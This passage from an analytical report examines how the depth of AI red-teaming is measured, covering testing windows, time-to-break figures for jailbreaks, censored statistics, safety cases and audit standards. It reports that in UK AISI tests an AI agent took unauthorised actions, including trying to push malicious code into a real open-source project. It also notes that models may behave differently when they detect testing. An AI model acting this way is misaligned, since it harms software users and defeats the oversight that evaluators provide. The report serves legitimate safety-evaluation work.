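| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | 5 |
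| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Length not stated; no formal assessment | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four private organisations | More than a month | More than 20 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | No access before release | 0 |

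Only the GPT-5.6 tests clearly reach 20 business days. Most of the others, including several from after the Code appeared in July 2025, fall so far short that they would not qualify even for AL1 by Charnock and colleagues' standard, however good the testers' access was. The rows also cover different kinds of work. For example, SecureBio measured what GPT-5.5 could do in biology, while the four organisations also tested GPT-5.6's safeguards.

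The figures depend on what people count. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR's access lasted until the release, it had the model for 20 business days, but it described its evaluation as taking three weeks. The two figures for o3 may likewise describe the same period, since 15 working days make three weeks. Giving start and end dates in the system card would remove most of this confusion.

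Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, before the release on 5 February. It indicated that its actual testing time was shorter than those dates suggest. Because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time, Apollo "decided to not provide any formal assessment". A count of tester-hours would still have included whatever work Apollo did, but its decision not to draw a conclusion from that work is more informative than the hours. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting that decision in the system card.

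### The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.1

Developers can also refuse access altogether. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 before UK AISI had tested it. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that the company had declined to submit the model. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, and similar US organisations did receive access. British officials worried that US companies were becoming more protectionist.

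Anthropic's reasons for keeping Mythos 5.1 out of UK pre-release testing are unconfirmed, and the company had not answered IT Pro's request for comment when the article appeared. One possible explanation is that Anthropic had limited the model to selected US organisations because of its abilities in cybersecurity and biology. However, Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the previous model, Mythos 5, had similar restrictions and UK AISI still tested it.

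Those earlier tests had gone wrong, which may or may not have influenced the decision. UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and a human reviewer rejected it. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. Investigators found no real-world harm, but Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. This problem goes beyond the leaks and staff burden that Charnock and colleagues discuss, because testers who remove a model's safeguards also need to contain what it does.

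The UK government responded that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute might not get to test new models from either company. That would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

A rule based only on hours could miss such a refusal, because a developer could replace the institute's hours with a contractor's and report the same total. UK AISI would also lose the chance to influence the safeguards before release, even if it tested the model later. The EU has given itself more power over access than Britain has. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, developers must grant the Commission access for its own evaluations. Uuk welcomed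 the draft because it covered model weights and the level of access a developer's employees have, but criticised it for leaving the length of evaluations to the Commission's discretion.

### Testing between launches

Developers can avoid some of the pressure of a release date by letting outsiders test continuously. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse under an arrangement not tied to any one launch. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week.

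OpenAI gave UK AISI unusually deep access, including helpful-only models, unreleased safeguards, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off certain protections so the institute could test parts of the system separately, and disabled the account bans that would have stopped an ordinary attacker. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to changes in the product, the classifiers and policy enforcement.

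The institute judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end of the most intensive period, developing a universal jailbreak of the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have led to a ban in ordinary use. Repeated rounds of testing over several months made this comparison possible, whereas a single week would have produced only one measurement.

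OpenAI concludes that ongoing collaborations can go deeper than one-off tests before a release. The example supports this, though OpenAI chose it and does not compare it with a one-off test of the same safeguards. Testers who spend months helping to improve a system may also find it harder to judge it independently. Because the system keeps changing, somebody still needs to test the version that the public receives. Deep access also makes findings harder to interpret. A flaw that UK AISI found with help from the monitor's private reasoning is real, but an attacker without that help might take far longer to find it.

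### Long windows with little work

The most obvious weakness of calendar time is that testers may work for only a small part of the window. Over 20 business days, two full-time testers can put in 320 hours, while one tester who works only on Fridays will put in 32, yet both tests meet the benchmark. Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming constant staffing, so that a longer window always brings more expert hours. Their argument for longer windows is therefore partly an argument for more hours.

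Real tests do not always fit the assumption. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming, so it may have spent as little as half of its working time on attacks. miclchen also warns that getting access seven days before a launch does not mean having seven days to test. The EU Code calls for adequate staffing, but it lets a developer rely on the outside evaluators' own assurances that they have enough people.

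Time without human work can still be useful, because automated tests can run overnight and testers may have their best ideas away from the keyboard. But a developer can make a long testing window much less useful by supplying a faulty checkpoint or limiting how many prompts testers may send. Charnock and colleagues note that prompt limits can leave evaluators with too few results to be statistically reliable.

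The 20-day figure may also become outdated. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the product's own flaws, and as AI systems take over more of the building and debugging, evaluators may need fewer days for the same test. Four weeks could then be too long for routine updates. But Uuk expects more capable models to require more elaborate tests, partly because they may behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them, so four weeks could be too short for the most important models.

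## The case for timing how long safeguards hold

Access and calendar time describe the conditions of a test. Some people would rather know its result, measured by how much expert work it took before the safeguards failed. They find this "time to break" the most useful figure because it gives some indication of how much effort a real attacker would need.

Testers nearly always get past a model's safeguards eventually. By December 2025, when UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its red team had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. A pass-or-fail test would therefore have given every system the same result, although some safeguards held for only minutes and others for most of a working day. Developers also describe their aims in terms of attackers' effort. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist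 for any model, and it tries to ensure that they take attackers considerable time to find.

Safe makers have used timed break-in tests for decades. Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing company, rates a safe TL-15 if skilled attackers with a listed set of tools cannot get in within 15 minutes of working time. Buyers understand that the safe can still be opened given more time, and a shop owner can use the rating to estimate how soon a guard needs to arrive.

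Time to break measures the strength of the safeguards rather than the depth of a test, but it helps readers judge depth. If specialists usually need about five hours to break safeguards of a certain kind, a 20-hour test by similar specialists had a good chance of finding a way through, but if they usually need 200 hours, the same test was shallow.

### Setting the clock

Ratings for safes work because the testing company defines what counts as getting in, which tools are allowed and when time is counted. AI developers have no common rules for these choices, and each one can greatly change the result.

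How long a safeguard is said to have held depends most on what counts as failure. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), US officials knew about the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5 by 12 June, three days after release. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor and found that weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. The safeguards lasted three days at most if failure means getting any blocked behaviour out of the model, but they had no known failure by 30 June if it means a universal jailbreak.

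Anthropic has an obvious interest in the second definition, but there is no agreed standard to hold it to. It has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they unlock, how much work it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily other people could obtain them. The last two also concern effort, but only after the jailbreak has been found. Other people may need only a minute to copy a jailbreak that took experts 40 hours to find.

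A definition of a successful jailbreak should also require useful answers, since an attack can make a model comply while making it less competent. When UK AISI compares safeguards across providers and subjects, it looks for a jailbreak that gets a model to give forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

How long safeguards hold also depends on who attacks them. A slow team makes safeguards look strong, so a developer that wanted a flattering time could hire inexperienced testers or give them poor access, just as a developer reporting hours of testing could pad the total. The report therefore has to describe the testers' experience and access level, and preferably their record against other models.

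Timing how long a safeguard holds requires deciding when to start and whether to count tester-hours or calendar days. Timing should also restart whenever the developer changes the system. During the 2025 tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened its prototypes between UK AISI's attacks, so a single total for all the rounds would have combined times for several different systems.

Attack tools are the hardest thing to account for when timing how long a safeguard holds. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI's red team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused a request. Suppose a team spends 2,400 hours building such software, uses it on 20 models, and breaks one of them in six hours. The time to break is six hours if building doesn't count, 126 if each model bears an equal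 share, and 2,406 if the attacker has to start from nothing. Each figure is valid for a different attacker. Someone who can download the tool needs only six hours, while someone without it might need all 2,406. Reporting building time and attack time separately would let readers work out the figure they need.

### The UK institute's times

UK AISI has the best-known series of measurements of how long safeguards hold. Its red team poses as an attacker, looks for a universal jailbreak, and records how much expert time it took to find one. Davies calls this a "pretty rough metric" and has said the team is working on better ones.

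The most widely quoted comparison is between two leading systems released six months apart. Both were tested on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Experts took 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards, because a publicly known attack still worked. The second system took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new universal jailbreak. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

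The improvement is real, but the factor of 40 is easy to misread. Part of the gap could come from who built the two systems rather than from six months of progress. UK AISI does not name the systems, and in its other tests the provider alone made a large difference. Davies gives about 30 minutes for one company's recent model and about five hours for another's. The two times also measure different work, because the testers looked up an old attack for the first system and had to invent one for the second. If somebody had published the new jailbreak the next day, the second system's time would also have dropped to minutes until the developer fixed the flaw.

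Differences within one model can be just as large. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects, because the company had concentrated its defences on biology. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to the summary of the talk. Greater intelligence did not seem to make models much more resistant to attack. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance. UK AISI attributes the stronger safeguards mainly to the money and work that companies put into them.

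| System and subject | Failure achieved | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, biology | Universal jailbreak, using a known attack | 10 minutes |
| System released six months later, biology | Universal jailbreak, using a new attack | Over 7 hours |
| One model, biology | Universal jailbreak | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful subjects | Universal jailbreak | About 10 minutes |
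| GPT-5.5, cyber | Universal jailbreak, including multi-step tasks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, cyber | Universal jailbreaks in every round, including long tasks | Often within hours |
| Claude Fable 5, cyber | Jailbreak for single answers | A few hours |
| Claude Fable 5, cyber | Partial success in multi-step tasks | About two more days |

For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, UK AISI's jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented UK AISI from checking the final set-up. The six-hour time to break therefore applies to an earlier configuration. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external campaigns, but that result does not measure how long an expert would have needed to find a new one.

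The GPT-5.6 results in July make this difference clearer. UK AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, and the institute attacked again, succeeding in every round. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact on public tests of offensive cyber skills, and the institute expected further testing to find similar attacks. If the repairs were making the safeguards much stronger, each round should have taken longer than the last. Readers can't tell whether that happened from OpenAI's phrase "often developed within hours", and a list of the times by round would have been more informative than any single figure. As in 2025, the testers also had inside information about the monitoring, so an ordinary attacker would probably have needed longer.

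The drop from seven hours in 2025 to six in 2026 does not show that safeguards declined, because the subject had changed from biology to cyber and the attackers had improved. CNAS notes that UK AISI developed a powerful new automated method in February 2026, and presents the GPT-5.5 result as a sign that jailbreaks had become easier to find. Davies had already observed that each advance by the defenders led his team to build more sophisticated attacks. A time to break needs a date because unchanged safeguards can become easier to break as methods improve.

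The series has gaps after GPT-5.6. UK AISI had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but the figure OpenAI put forward was a refusal rate from the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, refused 59%. A refusal rate cannot be converted into hours. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average, compared with two or three for Sol, and those 12 might take a few minutes. If the successes all came from one kind of request, an attacker who wanted something else might never succeed. The rate also covers only the model's own refusals, and an attacker would still have to get past the classifiers.

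### The interim result on Claude Fable 5

UK AISI tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards with manual attacks, automated attacks and probing by cybersecurity experts. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After roughly two more days, they had extended it to agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. The extended jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps, but could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. The institute was still modifying the attack when Anthropic published the card.

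UK AISI warned against comparing this result with the six hours for GPT-5.5 and concluding that Fable 5 was several times harder to break. It wrote that the time and effort were not a measure of the safeguards' relative robustness, nor directly comparable with its tests of other models, and it gave three reasons.

The results were interim. The institute had not achieved the full failure, so the time needed to reach it was unknown and could have been another day or several months. By the end of June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. This suggests that the full failure was hard to reach, though people who find jailbreaks don't always announce them.

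The testing window was also compressed. A team that always stops after three days can never record a time to break of ten days. Testers in a hurry may also choose the attack most likely to give some result before the deadline over a slower one that might have broken every safeguard.

The last reason is that the team had to adapt its methods substantially to long agentic tasks, which were new to it. Some of the two days went into work that had little to do with Fable 5 and would not have to be repeated for the next model. The reported time therefore probably overstates how long the institute would need for a second system with equally strong safeguards. The first two reasons have the opposite effect, because they mean that the full time to break was longer than the time reported. Nobody outside the institute can tell how far these effects cancel out.

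Logging the adaptation separately from the attack would remove much of the third problem. Testing an older model with the new methods would also help to a similar degree, because the tools would then account for less of the difference between the two times. UK AISI's warning is a good reason not to rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.5, but the result still shows that the safeguards were not close to unbreakable, since they failed for single answers within hours. It also shows that they were harder to break than those of the 10-minute system, since experts could not finish the job in about two further days.

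### Tests that end without a break

Many tests stop before anyone succeeds, and their times need special treatment. Suppose three teams look for a universal jailbreak in the same system. Team A finds one after 6 tester-hours and Team B after 40. Team C stops after 54 tester-hours without finding any, so we know only that its time to break is longer than that. Statisticians call such an observation *right-censored*. Medical trials produce the same kind of observation when a patient is still alive at the end of the study.

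Leaving out Team C would give an average of 23 hours, the mean of 6 and 40. Treating it as having succeeded when it stopped would give 33. Both figures are too low because they leave out some or all of Team C's evidence about how hard the system is to break.

A better estimate divides all the hours by the number of breaks. The teams worked 6 + 40 + 54 = 100 hours and achieved two breaks, or one for every 50 hours. This is the right calculation if the rate of success, *r*, is constant, so that a team has the same chance of succeeding in its fiftieth hour as in its first. The probability of the three results together is then proportional to:

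(r × e⁻⁶ʳ) × (r × e⁻⁴⁰ʳ) × e⁻⁵⁴ʳ = r² × e⁻¹⁰⁰ʳ

The first two brackets describe teams that broke through after 6 and 40 hours, and the last term describes a team that worked for 54 hours without breaking through. The expression is largest when r = 2/100, or 0.02 breaks per hour, which gives an average time to a break of 50 hours.

Even if safeguards take 50 hours to break on average, at that constant rate a team has an 11% chance of breaking them within 6 hours and an even chance within about 35. If ten equally good teams worked separately, the first break would come after about 5 hours on average. With only two breaks, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 14 hours to more than 400, so a system card that printed "50 hours" alone would make the estimate look far more exact than it was. If no team succeeds, the average can't be calculated, because the formula divides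 by the number of breaks, and the data can only support a lower limit.

The assumption of a constant success rate is the weakest part of the calculation, partly because the rate depends on the testers' skill. If Team A consisted of professionals and the other two teams of beginners, the professionals succeeded once in 6 hours and the beginners once in 94. The figure of 50 hours describes neither group, and it would badly mislead a developer worried about professionals.

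Learning is another problem, because it changes a team's success rate over time. A team may spend its first 40 hours finding out how the classifiers react and writing software, with almost no chance of success, and then improve quickly. Team C might have stopped just before its success rate rose. UK AISI developed its attack on Fable 5 in stages like this, using the jailbreak for single answers as the starting point for the agentic one. The rate can also fall if a team tries its best ideas first.

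Reused methods cause the most trouble, because the recorded time leaves out earlier work. If Team A brought its attack from a previous model, its 6 hours exclude most of the work. OpenAI says that its regular outside red-teamers build up knowledge and techniques over many launches. This makes them more useful as testers, but it also makes their times a worse guide to how long a newcomer would need. The five days that Trajectory Labs spent adapting an attack to Fable 5's launch safeguards likewise exclude the time it took to develop the original attack. If Team B had passed its method to Team C, the two results would not be independent, and Team C might have needed one hour instead of 54.

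The reason a team stopped also matters. The formula works if Team C stopped because its contract ran out. If the team gave up because it saw no way forward, or the developer ended the test because the testers were getting close, the stopping time contains information that the formula doesn't use.

A more cautious summary, which doesn't assume a constant rate, is that two of the three teams had still not succeeded after 6 hours, and one had not after 40. This is a simple case of the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to plot survival. It still requires teams of similar skill, and three teams give a very crude curve, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for a guarantee.

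The published tests of Fable 5's safeguards are hard to combine even in this way, because the testers were looking for different failures and their effort is given in hours, in days or not at all. 10a Labs worked for about 20 hours on one ransomware task and failed. Trajectory Labs spent roughly five days applying a published attack method and found no universal jailbreak, though it got some single answers and made limited progress on agentic tasks. A third company, ALICE, could not complete any of the tasks it was given, and Anthropic doesn't report how long it spent. Most of this work targeted Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. Elsewhere Anthropic cites a total of thousands of hours of red-teaming by governments, private organisations and its own staff. To estimate time to break from that total, a reader would need to know each team's hours, the failure it was looking for and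 why it stopped.

### From hours to a release decision

The time it takes to break a safeguard helps with a release decision only when someone connects it to harm. One way to do this is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches one for an imaginary developer of an AI assistant.

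The developer has a red team attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to evade them. It then puts the estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the AI model would add to the harm that malicious people could do, given that the extra effort will deter some of them. Testing continues after release. If evasion becomes easier, the estimated risk rises and the developer has to respond before it gets too high. The safety case combines these parts into an argument that the risk stays low.

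A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the time needed to break a safeguard affects such an argument. Suppose 100 people a year would misuse a model if they could. Fifty would spend up to 5 hours on a jailbreak, 40 would spend up to 50 hours, and 10 would spend up to 500 hours. Suppose also that a typical member of this group needs ten times as long as an expert red-teamer to find a jailbreak.

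| Expert time to break | Time for a typical attacker | People who get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 100 |
| 7 hours | 70 hours | 10 |
| 7 hours, if attackers take only five times as long | 35 hours | 50 |

Going from 10 minutes to seven hours stops 90 of the 100, assuming attackers take ten times as long as experts. If they take five times as long, five times as many get through. UK AISI expects novices to be far slower than its own staff, which is very plausible, but it doesn't say how much slower, and that is one of the numbers that matter most to the argument. The table counts successful jailbreaks, not disasters, since people who get through would still have to carry out the rest of their plan.

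The table also assumes that every attacker starts from nothing. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, all 100 attackers can use it until the developer blocks it. The safety case therefore depends as much on how quickly the developer fixes a safeguard as on how long it takes to break, just as a safe's rating is worth little if no guard ever comes. A jailbreak kept secret is worse in one respect, because the developer may not know there is anything to fix.

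Anthropic's card for Fable 5 contains the beginnings of such an argument. The company expected its classifiers to "hold up" against several days of nonstop attack by leading specialists, though it did not expect them to be perfectly robust. It promised to update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak became public, and later announced a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. The claim that the classifiers would hold up for several days is more useful than a claim of "extensive red-teaming", because a test could show it to be wrong.

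Whether UK AISI's test did so depends on what "hold up" means. If a jailbreak for single answers counts as a failure, the classifiers held for a few hours. If only a universal jailbreak that works reliably on long agentic tasks counts, they were still holding when the card came out. Anthropic's concern with large-scale harm suggests the second reading, but the card doesn't specify which is meant or how many experts the company had in mind. Three eight-hour days are 24 tester-hours for one expert and 120 for a team of five.

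Anthropic also doesn't explain why several days would be enough. At a hypothetical rate of $2,000 per person per day, five experts would cost $30,000 for three days. That would deter most hobbyists, but not a criminal group that hoped to steal millions from a bank. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 gives a partial answer. A serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, and if each needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's costs rise, exponentially according to OpenAI. If every jailbreak takes about the same effort, costs would rise only in proportion to the number of exchanges, but even at one hour each, 200 exchanges would take 200 hours. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker only has to find one. For a safety case about large attacks, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak that works throughout the operation therefore matters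 much more than the time needed to succeed on a single question.

A developer could make such an expectation testable by setting the terms beforehand. It might predict, for example, that three specialists with ordinary customer access would need at least 200 tester-hours to find one jailbreak that gets the model to complete eight of ten listed agentic tasks. If an outside team managed it in 60 hours, the prediction would be wrong, and the developer would have to strengthen the safeguards or explain why 60 hours was enough.

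## The case for a full written record and an independent judge

Hours of testing, the length of the testing window and the time taken to break a model all depend on conditions that the figures leave out, so some people conclude that no single number can capture depth. They want a structured written account of each test, and somebody competent and independent to examine the evidence behind it and state how much that evidence supports.

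Proponents want an independent judge as well as a full record because much of the evidence can't be public. A complete record of red-teaming would include working attacks, which criminals could copy. Most readers also lack the expertise to notice if the testers missed an obvious approach. Shareholders face a similar problem with company accounts. They see a few pages of figures and rely on an auditor who has examined the company's books to tell them whether the figures are fair.

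### How much one word can cover

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) gave an early reason for wanting fuller records. It compared six exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models attacked by visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference. All six were called red-teaming, but they differed in nearly everything that affects depth. One team looked for risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Teams of experts usually had fewer limits on time and computing power, and some received versions of the model without guardrails.

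These conditions influenced what people found. In one of the Claude exercises, some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so more difficult attacks may have gone untried. Anthropic released the full dataset of 38,961 attacks, the most complete disclosure of the six. A reader who saw only that number would think the testing was very thorough, and needs the rest of the account to see why it might not have been.

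Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none led to a full statement of costs. The sample is small and comes from the early years of the practice, but it supports the modest conclusion that readers learn almost nothing about depth from the word "red-teaming". Feffer and colleagues went further, writing that treating red-teaming as a solution to every risk "verges on security theater".

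Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, the organisers should state which version they will test, what kind of attacker they are considering, what would count as success, and who will be on the team. During the exercise, they should record what access the testers have, whether there is a time limit, and whether the testers' resources match those of a real adversary. Afterwards, they should report the time, computing power, money and expertise they used. They should also name any important risks that the team knowingly left untested, because readers can easily assume that a risk missing from the report was tested and no problem was found.

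OpenAI's white paper on external red-teaming (Ahmad et al.) shows that the developer makes many of these choices. The company sometimes gives testers open-ended instructions, to encourage them to look for new risks, and sometimes a fixed threat model and a set format for their findings. Some testers work through an API, which lets them automate tests, and others use the same product as the public. Two groups could therefore spend the same number of hours on quite different work.

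OpenAI's testers usually document the conversation that caused concern, the type of harm, its severity and how they decided on it. A developer needs this information to repair the model, but it is less useful for judging depth because it usually leaves out the time spent and the ideas that failed. A specialist who tries 30 approaches without success may leave almost no record, though those failures would be the best evidence that the safeguards were strong.

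Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that findings can go out of date when the model changes, and that testers may have research or business interests that benefit from early access. They also write that red-teaming needs to be paired with "externally specified thresholds", meaning that someone other than the developer should decide how much risk is too much.

### What the reporting templates ask

Two groups of researchers turned concerns like these into reporting templates in 2025. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for evaluations of every kind, including red-teaming, and draws on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. An audit card describes who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, the auditors should justify their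 choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a narrower and more detailed standard. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, for chemical and biological risks. The team came mainly from the evaluators METR and SecureBio, the research organisation GovAI and Stanford University, and consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. Several of its 28 criteria deal with elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do, for example by giving it better instructions or tools.

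| Subject | Audit card | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| People | Auditors' expertise, background and number | Qualifications of those who wrote and graded the test, and of any human comparison group |
| Time | Each auditor's time commitment, and whether the schedule allowed thorough testing | Effort spent on getting past safeguards, and time to consider the results before release |
| Access | Black-, grey- or white-box, documents supplied, anything withheld | Exact version tested, how it differs from the released one, and which safeguards were on |
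| Elicitation | Tools and supporting software | Methods, tools, extra training and limits on computing |
| Independence | Selection, payment, conflicts of interest and non-disclosure agreements | The developer's part in creating the test |
| Shelf life | Changes that would make the results obsolete | Expected improvement in the next three to six months |

STREAM is particularly useful for reporting red-teaming effort. A report earns half credit if it states which safeguards were active and whether anyone tried to get past them. For full credit, it must also describe how much effort they made, for instance in hours. In the standard's hypothetical example, a red team spends 240 hours over six weeks preparing its methods, then 12 more hours on a test that the model often refused to take. These details let a reader judge whether a low score means the model lacked the knowledge or the testers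 gave up early.

STREAM also asks developers to report what results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they recorded this before the test, publicly or with a credible third party. The same requirement would work well for red-teaming. A developer that defined "universal jailbreak" in advance could not narrow the definition after someone found one.

Both templates come with a scoring method. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving each a 0, 1 or 2 on every subject. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the auditors evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment, and no report scored 2 on either of those. The scale is coarse and the reports are now old, but the gaps were in what a reader interested in depth would check first. STREAM awards 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion, and McCaslin and colleagues consider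 a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

These scores measure disclosure rather than depth. Under the audit card system, auditors get full marks for review if they admit that nobody reviewed their work and explain why. A candid account of a two-hour test could score higher than a vague account of a two-month one. Readers can use the scores to see whether they have enough information to judge a test, but someone still has to judge it.

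Neither template fully suits open-ended red-teaming, and McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard is not sufficient for it. A benchmark has a fixed number of questions, so a score of 60% has a clear meaning and another team can repeat the test. Red-teamers choose each attempt in light of the last one and have no list to finish, so 60% of a red-teaming exercise is hard to define. The audit card applies to red-teaming and covers the number of people and their time, but it leaves the details of method to other guides. Its questions do not cover how many attempts the testers made, which ideas they abandoned, when they first succeeded or why they stopped. Without those details, nobody can estimate a time to break or tell whether a team stopped because it ran out of money or ideas.

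Testers would have to collect this information as they work. One expert whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that time and other resources are often difficult to measure in the chaos of an evaluation. A figure reconstructed a month later is likely to be even less accurate.

### Stating how much assurance a test gives

Even with an excellent record, readers must work out for themselves how confident to be. In graded assurance, the auditor states a level of confidence along with the conclusion. Auditors in other industries already distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the companies that build the most capable models. People at AVERI, a nonprofit institute that launched in January 2026, led the project. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute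 plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become the industry's auditor.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mainly black-box | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
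| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box, internal documents, staff interviews | Careless safety work and selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the areas they sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
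| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; includes hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

These assurance levels describe how far readers can rely on the auditor's conclusion, which may concern the whole company. They are easy to confuse with the access levels AL1 to AL3, which Charnock and colleagues proposed in the same month to describe what a developer gives its testers. Red-teaming is one part of the audit. It is limited at AAL-1 and extensive and targeted at AAL-2, where the auditors also check that the model they tested is the one the company released.

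The column listing what auditors may miss is the most useful for judging depth. In one example of an AAL-1 conclusion, auditors report that in three weeks of API access they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Unlike a bare statement of "no universal jailbreak", this conclusion gives the time and access along with the result, and its assurance level indicates that more skilful elicitation might have produced a different answer.

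The levels do not come with error rates, which is an important weakness. Nobody has measured how often an AAL-1 audit misses a flaw that an AAL-2 audit would find. The order of the levels is very plausible, since each adds time and access to the one below, but the size of the steps is based on expert opinion. A high level also does not indicate safety, because an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards were poor.

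Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. They call AAL-1 the peak of current practice, although Fortune (2026) described it as similar to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. Many actual tests would fall short of AAL-1, which typically takes a few weeks. UK AISI, for instance, had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

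An audit report under this scheme would state what the auditors examined, what they left out and why, including any access that the company refused. It would give the assurance level, the conclusions and the auditors' reservations, with enough reasoning for another auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps. The board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full version. The public would get a summary and the auditors' confirmation that it was fair. If a company withheld access without good reason, the auditors would count that against it. The report would also list the conditions each conclusion depended on, such as the model version and safeguard settings, and a conclusion would lapse if its conditions changed significantly.

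### Choosing the judge

The approach depends on who the judge is, and at present developers usually choose their own. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* says that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they have selected. Government institutes also test models, so "entirely" is too strong, but outside the EU they mostly depend on developers' cooperation.

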